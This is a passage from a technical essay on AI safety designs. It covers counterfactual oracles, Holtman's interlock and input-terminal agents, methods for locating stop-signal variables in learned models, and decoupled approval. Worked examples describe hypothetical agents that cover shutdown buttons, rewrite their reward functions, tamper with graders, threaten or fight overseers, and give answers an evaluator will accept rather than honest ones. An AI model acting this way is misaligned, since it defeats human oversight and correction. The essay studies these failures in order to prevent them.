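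Even with regular erasures, an oracle may still be able to tamper with its loss. Alex Turner, replying to Wei Dai, objected that a physical machine computes the loss, so an answer could affect it. Wei Dai suggested storing the answer in a memory buffer and measuring its distance from an independently produced label. Christiano added that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for hacking the grader, so the danger depends on what kind of system training happens to produce. A network with the goal of keeping its real error small behaves the same as one with the goal of keeping its recorded error small, until one of them has a chance to tamper.

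Wei Dai then pointed out that even a network whose objective is a small real error could reduce that error by changing the label. The design needs a network that minimises its error as if it had no influence on the label, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

A trained system might also give a bad answer now to make later questions easier. Some training methods directly favour this, such as one that scrambles the network after every failure and so keeps only networks that go on succeeding. Gradient descent on the current episode's loss discourages it. Evan Hubinger replied that gradient descent could still produce a farsighted system if such systems are simpler or easier to find.

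### Answers for people who will read them

More recent proposals have partly moved away from the premise that nobody reads the answer, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses it. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI", a predictor without goals of its own, and suggests asking it questions on the assumption that its output is immediately deleted. If this assumption contradicts the training data, the probability of an answer given the assumption is undefined, and any answer counts as correct. The compensation term in utility indifference fails in the same way when a model assigns zero probability to a button press. As a precaution, a second copy of the predictor can judge whether revealing an answer would do harm, without changing the answer.

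Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the premise that an oracle should answer as if nobody will read its answer. People who ask a question know they will read the answer, so an answer that assumes otherwise describes the wrong world. For example, the company's investors read an answer of 6, and the company then earns 7.8.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) instead proposes training the predictor on questions about what would happen if it gave a particular answer $q$, for many values of $q$. The paper describes evaluating these questions accurately as an open problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that uses such predictions to choose which answer to publish. The predictor learns from a fixed data set and gets no training signal from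 the effects of its answers. A separate program then looks for an answer that remains correct once people have read it. For the company, the program solves $q = 4.2 + 0.6q$ and publishes 10.5.

This is the same number that a counterfactual oracle gives when its design has failed completely, but the system arrives at it differently. Engineers write the rule for choosing an answer into a program that people can inspect, and training doesn't reward the predictor for moving profits.

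Sometimes more than one answer would come true if announced. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues let the program choose among such answers using criteria that people have written and can audit. Heitzig prefers to remove the choice by reporting a set of values. This must be the smallest set that always contains the result, however readers narrow it down, and that includes only values that can occur. For simple questions, the set can be an interval between the value that would occur if nobody read the answer and the self-fulfilling value that repeated asking would reach. For the company, the interval is 6 to 10.5, provided that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those that its individual values would provoke.

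Better scoring rules can solve only part of this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a forecast's influence is limited, a scoring rule for yes-or-no questions can bring the best-scoring answer arbitrarily close to one that stays true after publication. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers forecasters who give a separate forecast for each action people might take, and scores them on both the action taken and its outcome.

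These methods need a model of how people react to many possible answers, but each episode shows the reaction to only one. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Without such data, modest errors in the model can have large effects. Suppose the predictor has seen only forecasts close to 6, and in its model profits rise by 0.7, instead of the true 0.6, for each unit added to the forecast. The model still correctly predicts a profit of 7.8 after a forecast of 6. But the program would now publish 12, and the company would earn 11.4.

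## Writing the button into the planning model by hand

Holtman's oracle avoids one kind of modelling error because the designer blanks the screen in the planning model by hand. Holtman applies the same method, called counterfactual planning, to agents with stop buttons. The designer draws the large-scale graph of the planning model and decides what pressing the button does in it, while learning fills in only the details. Of all the belief-dependent designs, this is the most explicit attempt to reduce dependence on which variables a learned model happens to contain.

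### What the designer writes and what the agent learns

The agent keeps a record of each state it observes, the action it takes and the state that follows. A learning system uses this record to produce a predictor $L(s',s,a)$, which should approximate $S(s',s,a)$, the true probability that state $s'$ follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

At every time step, the agent's program builds a new planning model that starts from the current state. The designer has already fixed the model's graph, including which nodes are actions, states and rewards, and how the arrows connect them. The program searches this model for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and the agent takes that policy's first action in the real world.

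The designer of a counterfactual planner deliberately makes its graph wrong, whereas an ordinary planner's graph is as accurate as the designer can make it. Holtman's simplest example is an agent whose planning model ends after $N$ steps, although the agent goes on acting indefinitely. This agent never gives up reward for a larger gain that would arrive more than $N$ steps later. The restriction works whatever variables $L$ contains, because the program only has to count steps.

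### The interlock agent

A safety interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine under certain conditions. Holtman's interlock agent takes the best action from its planning model in "go" mode and does nothing in "stop" mode. It switches permanently to stop mode if someone presses the button, if it has run longer than a set time, or if the expected total reward in its planning model exceeds a limit. The limit should stop an agent that is gaining power too fast for people to react, but it won't be triggered by an increase in power that $L$ fails to predict.

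The planning model has no modes. In it, people can press the button, but the agent keeps working. The robot with the stop button expects 10 from its shift if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it covers the button, so it leaves the button alone. It doesn't need a compensation term or an estimate of how likely a press is.

The interlock agent can know about the button, and even predict when the supervisor will press it, because a press doesn't stop the agent in the model it plans with. Hiding the button is different, because a curious agent might discover it, and the agent's behaviour would then depend on the rest of its design.

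Holtman rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would still remove its interlocks because they reduce the reward it can earn in the long run. He answers that this objection treats the agent in the planning model and the agent in the real world as the same agent. Only the agent in the planning model maximises the reward function, and it has no interlocks to remove. The real agent just carries out the actions that the search selects.

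The design depends on where the stop takes place. In Holtman's version, the agent's own program replaces the planned command with "do nothing". Suppose the button instead trips a relay that cuts the power to the robot's motors. The motors are part of the environment, so $L$ has to predict what they do, and an accurate predictor will predict that a command to drive has no effect after a press. The stop is then back in the planning model, inside the learned part, and the robot values leaving the button at 8 and covering it at 9. A less accurate predictor that missed the relay would have been safer, because it would have kept the stop out of the planning model.

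Careless record-keeping could have the same effect. Suppose that, after a press, the program records the command the planner chose, "drive", instead of the "do nothing" that it actually sent. The records then show the robot standing still when told to drive, and $L$ acquires a copy of the stopping mechanism. If $L$ gives a probability of $v$ that a press blocks later commands, leaving the button alone is worth

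$$10(1-0.2v) = 10-2v,$$

and the robot covers the button once $v$ exceeds one half. A different faulty copy could make the robot useless instead of dangerous. If $L$ predicted that every command would fail, all plans would be worth the same, and the robot might freeze.

### The input-terminal agent

Designers are unlikely to write a good reward function at the first attempt, so Holtman also describes an agent whose reward function people can replace through a terminal. For example, owners who want to make people happy might first reward the agent for the number of smiling people. If the agent starts giving people drugs that make them smile, the owners can send it a new function that doesn't count those people.

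The terminal creates a danger of its own if the planning model is accurate. Suppose the agent scores each time step with whatever function is on the terminal at that step, and the current function counts new paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the step to enter a new function that always returns $10^{10000}$. Over two steps, with a discount factor of $\gamma$, making paperclips first is worth at most $10 + 10\gamma$, while rewriting the function is worth $10^{10000}\gamma$, so the agent rewrites the function. If people guarded the terminal, the agent would fight them for control of it even with only a 1% chance of winning.

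In the safer version, the designer redraws the arrows so that the function on the terminal at the start of the plan scores every later step, and deletes the arrows from later terminal signals to later actions. Entering the new function now has no effect on the second step's reward. Both actions give the same reward in that step, so the choice depends only on the 10 paperclips from the first step. When people actually enter a new function, the next planning model starts with it.

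This is a TI-ignoring form of current-reward-function optimisation, implemented by changing the graph. Holtman had earlier obtained exactly the same behaviour by adding a balancing term to an agent's reward, similar to the compensation term in utility indifference. He finds the redrawn graph much easier to understand.

The graph gives the terminal signal its own node, which the learning system can't omit or merge with another. But the reward function still depends on the learned part of the state to identify paperclips. A robot whose model has one variable, "progress", for both its deliveries and its points could still gain by editing its settings file, because the redrawn arrows don't separate deliveries from points.

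### How accurate the predictor must be

Holtman calls a learning system reasonable if, from some time onwards, its predictor $L$ approximates the true dynamics $S$ well enough ($L \approx S$). What counts as well enough depends on the application, and could be a minimum score on a benchmark that compares $L$ with $S$. Perfect learning, where $L = S$, is generally impossible in complex environments.

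If the stop happens in the agent's program, an agent that learns perfectly has no direct incentive to prevent a button press. An agent with a high benchmark score may still have that incentive, because errors about rare presses barely affect an average score.

Suppose $L$ predicts that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy the agent's paperclip factory. No such explosives exist. In the planning model, the agent could keep working after a press but would have no factory to work in, so it has a reason to prevent presses. A single real press would show that the prediction is wrong, but an agent that succeeds in preventing presses never observes one.

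Some errors would remain even with data from real presses. The planning model has to predict what happens when the agent keeps working after a press, but the interlock always prevents the agent from doing so. If $L$ wrongly predicted that the motors would burn out when the robot drove on after a press, no ordinary record would contradict it. Engineers could collect the missing data by disconnecting the interlock in a safe place, pressing the button and letting the robot carry on.

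Holtman also describes predictors that fit all the past data while ignoring the agent's actions. For example, if a robot always turns left at red doors and right at blue ones, a lookup table can always correctly predict its next location from the colour of the door. Another predictor could contain a simulation of the agent's own computer, perhaps built from design documents the agent found online. It would work out the motors' movements from the simulated computer's output, not from the action the planner is considering. Either predictor gives the same future whatever action the planner considers, so the planner has no basis for choosing between actions.

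This is why a predictor must be accurate for every combination of state and action, including those missing from the record. Nobody can test every combination in a complex environment. Holtman relies on two safeguards, random exploration and a preference for simpler predictors.

Exploration works well against the lookup table. If the robot chooses a direction at random 5% of the time, it takes the unusual turn on 2.5% of its visits to a door. A predictor that ignores the action then loses about 0.17 bits per visit, more than a hundred times the 0.0015 bits per step that a model could save by predicting rare button presses perfectly. So exploration strongly favors models that take actions into account, but does little to correct their predictions about the button. Exploration also stops when the interlock does, since an agent in stop mode takes no random actions.

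Exploration can be dangerous however good the robot's planning model is. If on 1% of its shifts the robot decides at random whether to cover the button, and covers it half of those times, it will disable the button about once in 200 shifts.

A preference for simplicity also counts against the lookup table, which needs an entry for every state, whereas one short rule can describe where a left turn leads. The same preference favours leaving out the button, which does no harm here because the planning model doesn't need the button and the real interlock reads its signal directly. Merging the press with the robot's inability to move is riskier, because if $L$ has a single variable for both, the stop may return to the planning model along with the press.

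### Locating "I get turned off"

One critic of the interlock design imagined an advanced agent's world model as a huge causal graph that the agent learns from scratch and keeps changing. If engineers knew which node meant "I get turned off", they could block every inference that passed through it, but the critic thought it would be hard to find that node reliably. If engineers deleted the node, the agent could reinvent it. The agent could also work out that it might be turned off without ever having experienced this, or represent being turned off in four unconnected ways, all of which the engineers would have to find.

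Holtman replied that the designer doesn't need to look for the node. The designer writes the part of the planning model that determines whether the agent can act after a press, and the learning system can change only $L$. Holtman added that almost every machine-learning agent combines handwritten and learned parts in a similar way. Holtman also thought that a good learning system was very unlikely to put a copy of the stopping mechanism inside $L$.

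This is a strong reply when the program itself stops the agent and records the commands it actually sends. An accurate $L$ then has no shutdown effect to represent, because in the environment that $L$ describes, pressing the button doesn't stop commands from working. The reply fails for the relay, where "I get turned off" is a fact about the environment that a capable learner may well represent in several ways. Suppose four variables each account for a quarter of the robot's stops and engineers remove three of them. Leaving the button alone is then worth 9.5, so the robot doesn't use the cover if doing so lowers its score by 1, but it would use a cover that lowered its score by 0.1.

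Another critic objected that Holtman's 2019 proofs about an agent that accepts shutdown assume a known environment and a known ontology, the set of categories the agent uses to describe the world. A designer can pick out the event "someone presses the shutdown button" only if both are known, and nobody knows how to do this reliably in a learned model.

Holtman called that last claim misleading, because engineers routinely pick out simple on/off signals in the models that existing agents use, including learned models. The critic accepted this for existing agents but asked how a more advanced agent would distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman answered that it doesn't have to, because any press stops the agent, whatever caused it. Holtman didn't trust a learned classifier to tell people from rocks in every possible emergency, and preferred to accept that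 a falling rock might sometimes stop the agent unnecessarily.

Defining a "press" as a signal on a wire settles what the word refers to. A person's political beliefs or fondness for pandas can't be defined this way, because no wire carries them into the agent's computer. The definition also limits what the design can guarantee. If a supervisor wants to stop the robot but can't reach the panel, no signal is sent and the interlock does nothing.

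The two also disagreed about whether testing could make up for a model that engineers can't interpret. Holtman would test the agent thoroughly and then keep its surroundings similar to those in the tests. For instance, engineers could keep a paperclip-making agent inside its factory and keep intruders and radically new technology out. The critic doubted that anyone could keep the world that stable for a very advanced agent, or that people would necessarily survive the tests. Holtman claims only that barriers, human oversight and automatic interlocks reduce the risk, and that nothing can reduce it to zero. He advises against building a system that rebuilds its whole reasoning and might change its categories as it does so.

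Holtman also acknowledged that the 2019 proofs concern an agent that, by definition, can't make certain prediction errors, and that a learning agent's errors can make the safety layer less effective. So the critic is right about the scope of the proofs, although engineers can identify the button's signal, as Holtman says.

### What stays in the learned part

The redrawn graph removes the agent's interest in the terminal's signal, but not in the terminal itself, which a paperclip maker could use for scrap metal and spare parts. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby. Suppose the terminal contains enough metal for 40 paperclips, and the agent could make 60 in the time it would take to fetch it. The agent leaves it alone. But if $L$ overestimates the metal and predicts 80 paperclips, the agent takes the terminal apart. The error has nothing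 to do with stopping or rewards, and the designer's graph can't prevent it.

The robot that saves energy by parking against the panel would also still block its button, as it does under utility indifference.

The agent's predictions about people can also give it an indirect incentive to control the button. In the planning model, pressing the button has no effect on the agent, but the people there may still believe that it works. Holtman considers an agent that plans to threaten people until they help it make paperclips. An accurate model of their psychology would predict that the threats work better if the agent blocks the button first. This incentive comes from the learned part of the model, which predicts people's beliefs and behaviour. It disappears if the agent predicts that its overseers will always reach the button first. The limit on expected reward might also stop the agent before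 it begins, if it expects the plan to earn more than the limit allows.

The people in the input-terminal agent's planning model can't correct the agent, because their terminal doesn't work. In simulations that Holtman describes, they end up physically attacking the agent, which affects how it behaves towards real people, who have a working terminal.

The interlock can also serve as part of a trap. Holtman proposes a honeypot button that gives the agent a large reward in the planning model but stops the agent in reality. An alarmed zone surrounds the button. The penalty for being detected there is smaller than in the zones around the paperclip counter and the computer, so an agent that finds a way to fool the alarms should go for the button first. Because the planning model contains no interlock, the agent has no reason to disable the interlock beforehand.

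The paperclip agent described earlier could expect 400,000 from honest work and at most 500,000 from tampering with the counter. Suppose the honeypot is worth 600,000, and the penalty for detection is 1,000,000 at the honeypot and 2,000,000 at the counter. If the raid takes negligible time and the agent expects to return to work afterwards, raiding the honeypot is worthwhile when the estimated chance of detection is below 60%. Tampering with the counter becomes worthwhile only below 5%, and even then the honeypot offers more. The trap depends on the learned model, because an agent whose model omits the honeypot will tamper with the counter without raiding the honeypot first.

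As with utility indifference, stopping the main agent doesn't stop any helpers it has built, and those helpers would probably have no interlocks of their own. Holtman's limit on expected reward applies to the combined power of the agent and its helpers, and could stop the agent before it finishes building its first helper. But if their combined power exceeds the limit only after a helper has started running, the helper will keep running after the main agent stops.

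Holtman suggests further changes for planning models that people can interpret, such as one that lists the physical objects around the agent and their positions. A designer could add an imaginary barrier around the agent's computer, or give the people in the model powerful weapons so that the agent doesn't expect to win a fight. For the input-terminal agent, stronger people could make matters worse, because they may attack it. These edits go beyond the large-scale graph and require the designer to know which parts of the learned state represent the computer and the people.

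## Finding the variable in a learned model

Like Holtman's further edits, the other belief-dependent designs require the designer to find particular variables in a learned model. Before editing or relying on a learned variable, a designer would have to establish four things:

- Existence: the model has a separate variable for the stop signal, the reward parameters or whatever else the design refers to.
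- Tracking: that variable changes when the real thing changes, including when the agent's own actions change it.
- Use: the agent's plans depend on the variable.
- No second copy: nothing else in the model does the same work.

If a robot's model merges button presses with other stops, it has no separate variable for presses. The robot that attributes its stops to its supervisor's walk does have a variable that tracks real presses, but its plans don't use it. The robot that attributes some stops to the signal and the rest to faults has a second copy of the press variable.

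### What choices reveal

Richens and Everitt's theorems show that an observer can recover a sufficiently adaptable agent's model from its choices alone. However, Levine points out that the result does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents that model internally.

If the causal model an observer extracts from an agent's choices has an arrow from the stop signal to stopping, the agent chooses as if that arrow existed. Comparing the extracted model with the real button gives evidence that a variable in the agent tracks the button and that the agent uses it. But the designer can't tell from the extracted model where to make an edit, or whether the agent has a second copy of the variable, because two variables that jointly control stopping can produce the same choices as one.

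The observer also has to know the agent's goal. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour, because the same choices fit many combinations of goal and model. Suppose a robot leaves its button alone. It may want to finish its shift but believe that the cover doesn't work, so that leaving the button is worth 8 and covering it is worth 7. Or it may know that the cover works but value being stopped as much as finishing, so that leaving the button is worth 10 and covering it is worth 9. If the robot were then shown that the cover works, it would start using it only in the first case.

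### Reading activations

Other methods examine a neural network's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it computes an output. Researchers train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict a known quantity, such as whether the stop signal is on, from those activations. If the probe predicts accurately on new data, the activations contain information about that quantity.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong and scored them by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. In Breakout, linear probes scored 0.85 and 0.81 for the ball's horizontal position, but only 0.58 and 0.57 for its vertical position. Probes on the raw pixels did worse than guessing the average, so the models had made the ball's position much easier to read.

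For the player's paddle, the probes scored above 0.999, but a probe on the raw pixels scored 0.9989, so the result is weak evidence about what the models learned. The same could happen with the robot if a lamp on the panel lights up whenever someone sends a stop signal. A probe could detect the lamp in the camera image even if training had not produced a variable for the signal.

It is also uncertain whether newer systems contain the variable at all. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) looked for physical quantities in current world models and concluded that their training objectives do not produce faithful models of how environments change.

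Even if a probe can read a variable accurately, the model may wrongly predict how actions change it. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested this on Cheetah, a simulated running animal, with three separately trained versions of a video-prediction model called LeWorldModel. The test had three stages:

| Stage | What it checks | $R^2$ across the three versions |
|---|---|---|
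| Current state | Can a probe read the animal's speed? | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| Real effects | Can a probe detect how a change in the joint commands altered the speed five steps later? | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Imagined effects | Does the model's own prediction show the same effect? | −6.3 to −3.4 |

In the last row, all three versions did far worse than a model that predicted no effect at all, which would score 0. Overall, their predictions changed in roughly the right way, but the part concerning speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice its size.

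The failure isn't universal. Five versions of another model, PreJEPA, scored close to 0 on the same task. On a second task, in which a simulated finger spins an object, one of three LeWorldModel versions scored below 0 and the other two scored about 0.3 and 0.4.

Similarly, a robot's model could always register correctly whether the button has a cover and still be wrong about what the cover does. To test tracking, engineers have to carry out the action and compare the result with the model's prediction. They can't rely on accurate reward predictions instead, because a model can predict reward well and the effects of actions badly. Vakalis compared five sizes of the TD-MPC2 model and found that the largest was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting how actions would move the animal.

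### Changing activations

To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as it should. Zhang pushed one model's activations in the directions the probes had found. Larger pushes changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. This is weak evidence, because a large push in almost any direction would probably disturb the predictions more than a small one. The correlations also don't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Zhang acknowledges that pushing along a single direction is a coarse test.

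*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The agent has no explicit world model, but probes could predict from its activations where it would later step and which way it would push each box.

The researchers built 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 25 with a short and a long route for a box. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on that route, and its direction for the appropriate move to those at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with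 random directions of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe direction | Agent's route: random direction | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control makes this good evidence that the agent uses the plans. The experiment also illustrates the problem of second copies, because probes could read the plans about equally well at all three layers. Copies in the other layers might explain why editing the first layer failed to redirect the box in 44% of cases, though we can't tell from this experiment. Bush and colleagues also reapplied part of the edit at every step, so a designer couldn't assume that a single edit would last.

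Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about how a network works. Researchers write down a small causal model of the computation and match each of its variables to particular activations. They then copy the activations for one variable from one run of the network into another. If the output changes as the causal model predicts, those activations probably play the role of that variable.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model read stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks, and answered questions about what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers hypothesized that the model first finds the position of the right drink in the story and then fetches the word for it.

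In one pair of stories, the correct answer to the first was "coffee", the second drink in that story, and the correct answer to the other was "tea", the first drink in that one. Copying only the position from the tea story into the coffee story should make the network answer "beer", the coffee story's first drink, which is wrong for both stories. The network consistently did this when the researchers copied activations from any layer between 34 and 52. When they copied activations from a layer after 56, it answered "tea", and the corresponding change occurred in all 80 cases they tested.

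The network stores two copies of the position, one alongside the drink and one at the end of the question, and finds the answer by matching them. Changing one copy made it retrieve a different drink. If a robot's model stored its stop signal this way, editing one copy might change what the signal affects without removing its influence.

Causal abstraction can also find variables that aren't there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the maps between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, an algorithm for a language task perfectly matched networks with random weights. A designer with a flexible enough map could therefore "find" a stop signal in a model that has none. Allowing only linear maps avoids this, but misses a signal that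 the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complicated the map should be. A designer could at least run the same search on an untrained network and distrust any method that succeeds there.

A designer can look for a second copy by editing the variable and measuring how much of its effect remains. Suppose the designer holds the robot's stop signal at its default value in the planning model and removes any penalty for using the cover. If nothing else carries the effect, leaving the button uncovered and covering it are both worth 8. If a share $w$ of the stops in the model comes from faults that the cover prevents, covering the button is worth $8+2w$. A difference of 0.3 would mean that 15% of the effect runs through something other than the signal. But this method detects only copies that are active during the test. A test on day shifts,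 for example, won't find a variable that predicts stops only on night shifts.

### Translating between models

These tests start from a quantity the designer can name, but the learned model may divide the world into different variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a hidden variable in one model must be a function of the hidden variables in another. They assume that the two models make the same predictions about some observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each model's hidden variables fully explain the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

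A hidden variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the observations are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The other is redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Either of two well-separated parts of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one part give no further information about the other.

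If the designer's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent, the other model's hidden variables must determine it. Any information the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ share has to pass through those hidden variables, and $\Lambda$ is part of that shared information. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. The other model could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its hidden variable, so $\Lambda$ has to be a function of each.

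Suppose the robot's stop signal always lights a lamp and adds an entry to the building's log, and the lamp and the log have no other connection. Any model that predicts both correctly and explains why they occur together must then contain enough information to determine whether someone sent the signal. This gives a designer evidence that the information exists without looking inside the network, but the model may spread it over many variables, and the robot's plans may not use it.

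Preferences are harder to translate, because a single click doesn't reveal how much someone likes pandas. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a similar case, a biased coin flipped in two batches of 1,000. Neither batch reveals the exact bias, but unless the coin is nearly fair, both almost always reveal which side it favours. So any model that explains the connection between the batches must contain that coarser fact, at least approximately. Many clicks might likewise establish that a user prefers pandas to cats, but not by how much.

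The theorem also holds approximately if each observation leaves at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about the variable. For rare events, this tolerance can make the guarantee empty. A button press that happens once in 10,000 steps has only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty per step. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0015, even an observation that reveals nothing about the press meets the redundancy condition.

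### Asking the system

Another approach is to train the system to report what its model contains. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted images look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may contain the information that the cameras are no longer reliable, even though the predicted images look fine. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the system to report such information honestly. The Alignment Research Center, for which the three wrote the report, describes the main difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

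Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value most probable according to the system's own model, and truthful if it is correct. They show that rewarding answers that people judge correct may instead produce an "evaluation simulator", a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would accept.

Suppose a supervisor asks the robot whether its button is covered and checks the answer with a camera. On 2% of shifts, glare makes a covered button look bare, and the robot can tell when there is glare. Honest answers earn reward on 98% of shifts, while answers that predict the supervisor's judgement earn it on every shift. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes that can be learned during training, every agent that maximises this reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.

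Removing the glare during training doesn't solve the problem, because both ways of answering then earn full reward and training may produce either. The two will give different answers the first time there is glare after deployment. The impossibility theorem covers training methods that don't favor any one of several equally capable agents. It doesn't rule out methods that also use evidence from inside the network, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work.

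Even an honest system would answer only some of the designer's questions. The proofs cover questions about the value of a variable, such as whether the button is covered. They don't cover questions about causal structure, such as whether the stop signal is what stops the motors, or questions about variables missing from the system's model.

### Two models in one diagram

A designer who understands the button correctly may still be wrong about what the robot believes. A notation developed by Foxabbott and colleagues can express this. It extends the multi-agent influence diagram, a causal influence diagram in which several decision-makers each have their own decisions and utility, to cases of incomplete information. The extended version contains a set of subjective models, one of which describes the actual situation. Each model consists of a diagram and each decision-maker's beliefs about which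 subjective model is correct.

For the robot that blames faults for its stops, three subjective models are enough:

| Subjective model | What stops the robot | Model the designer believes | Model the robot believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | The stop signal | Designer's view | Robot's view |
| Designer's view | The stop signal | Designer's view | Designer's view |
| Robot's view | Faults | Robot's view | Robot's view |

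Suppose the robot has a path-specific objective that holds the stop signal at its default value. The designer believes that leaving the button uncovered is worth 8 to the robot and covering it is worth 7, so inspecting the panel seems a waste of time. The robot also values leaving it uncovered at 8 but values covering it at 9, so it covers the button, and nobody checks the panel. An ordinary influence diagram can't represent this mistake, because the designer has drawn the button's causes and effects correctly.

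Game theorists usually assume that people's different beliefs come from a common prior, a shared set of initial probabilities that each person has updated on different information. In this example, a common prior would have to give the actual situation zero probability, because neither party considers it possible. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore drop the assumption.

They also find the standard Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory here, because it lets an agent expect others to act irrationally given the beliefs it attributes to them. Their alternative limits how many levels of beliefs about beliefs each agent has. At the lowest level, an agent treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed and finds its best response. Agents one level up then respond to that best response, and so on.

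The robot's diagram could also leave out the stop signal, so the notation can represent a missing signal as well as a misplaced one. But someone still has to find out what the robot's diagram contains.

### How long a test stays valid

Further training can change the result of a test on a network. Bush and colleagues saved their Sokoban agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Over that period, the agent became better at using extra computing time as probes decoded its plans more accurately. An early test would have missed a variable that mattered later.

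Further training can also undo a successful edit. Suppose engineers remove the arrow from the stop signal to stopping in the robot's predictive model and then resume training. The model now predicts stops badly, so training favours any other variable that can predict them, such as faults. As its predictions recover, the model forms a second copy of the stop-signal variable. Engineers could avoid this by editing only a separate planning model, but then they would have to find the variable again whenever they updated that model from the predictive one.

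### How many choices are enough

If designers have to repeat their tests after every round of training, the effort each test takes matters. For behavioural extraction, nobody yet knows how many observed choices are enough. Richens and Everitt's algorithm requires the exact probability with which the agent chooses each action, but a real observer sees only one choice at a time. Levine poses the open problem of how many experiments an observer needs to recover the causal graph, and its probabilities to within a chosen error. Levine assumes that the agent's utility function is known and that the utility it achieves is never more than $\delta$ below the best possible.

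The driver choosing between the valley and hill roads shows why this is difficult even with two variables, rain and flooding. Suppose rain causes a flood with probability 0.5 and the driver may lose up to 0.1 in expected utility. The driver can choose almost at random when the two roads differ in value by less than about 0.2. If the driver takes the better road 60% of the time, an observer needs about 130 choices to identify the better road with 99% confidence. At 51%, the observer needs about 13,500.

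More observations can't remove all the uncertainty. An optimal driver would switch roads when the observer's lottery reaches $q=0.5$, but this driver's usual choice could switch anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The observer's estimate of the probability of a flood could then be from 0.42 to 0.63.

Richens and Everitt measured how errors in the extracted model vary with the agent's shortfall in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. Levine suggests starting with cases of the same size, where researchers can calculate exactly which models fit an agent's behaviour and then measure how much worse the extraction algorithm does with a limited sample of choices.

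## Learned policies and language-model agents

Most current AI agents have no separate planning model for a designer to find or edit. A language-model agent is a neural network that reads text, including its instructions and the results of its earlier commands, and writes the next command. If it predicts what a command will do, the same network makes the prediction and chooses the command. Researchers have therefore applied the idea behind path-specific objectives to training, cutting the path in the feedback that adjusts the network instead of in a model the agent plans with.

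### Rating an action the agent did not take

An early version is decoupled approval, introduced in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020). The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action. In the simplest approval method, the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, so training reinforces any action that corrupts its own rating. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and asks for a rating of the other.

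Suppose a robot can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper with the rating program, which deserves 0 but makes the program return 10 for any action it is asked to rate. If the robot does each half the time and gets a rating for what it did, work earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so training makes tampering more common. If the robot instead asks about a separately drawn action, the rating for work is 1 half the time and 10 half the time, an average of 5.5. The rating for tampering is 0 half the time and 10 half the time, an average of 5. More generally, if the robot tampers with probability $p$, the average is $1+9p$ for work and $10p$ for tampering, so work's average is higher by $1-p$.

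This calculation doesn't involve the robot's beliefs, but it assumes that tampering corrupts every rating in the same way. If tampering raised only the ratings of tampering, questions about work would always return a rating of 1, while questions about tampering would still return an average of $10p$. Training would then favour tampering once $p$ was above 0.1.

### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes later rewards from the training signal. When ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the choice an agent made at step $t$, it credits that choice with all the reward that followed:

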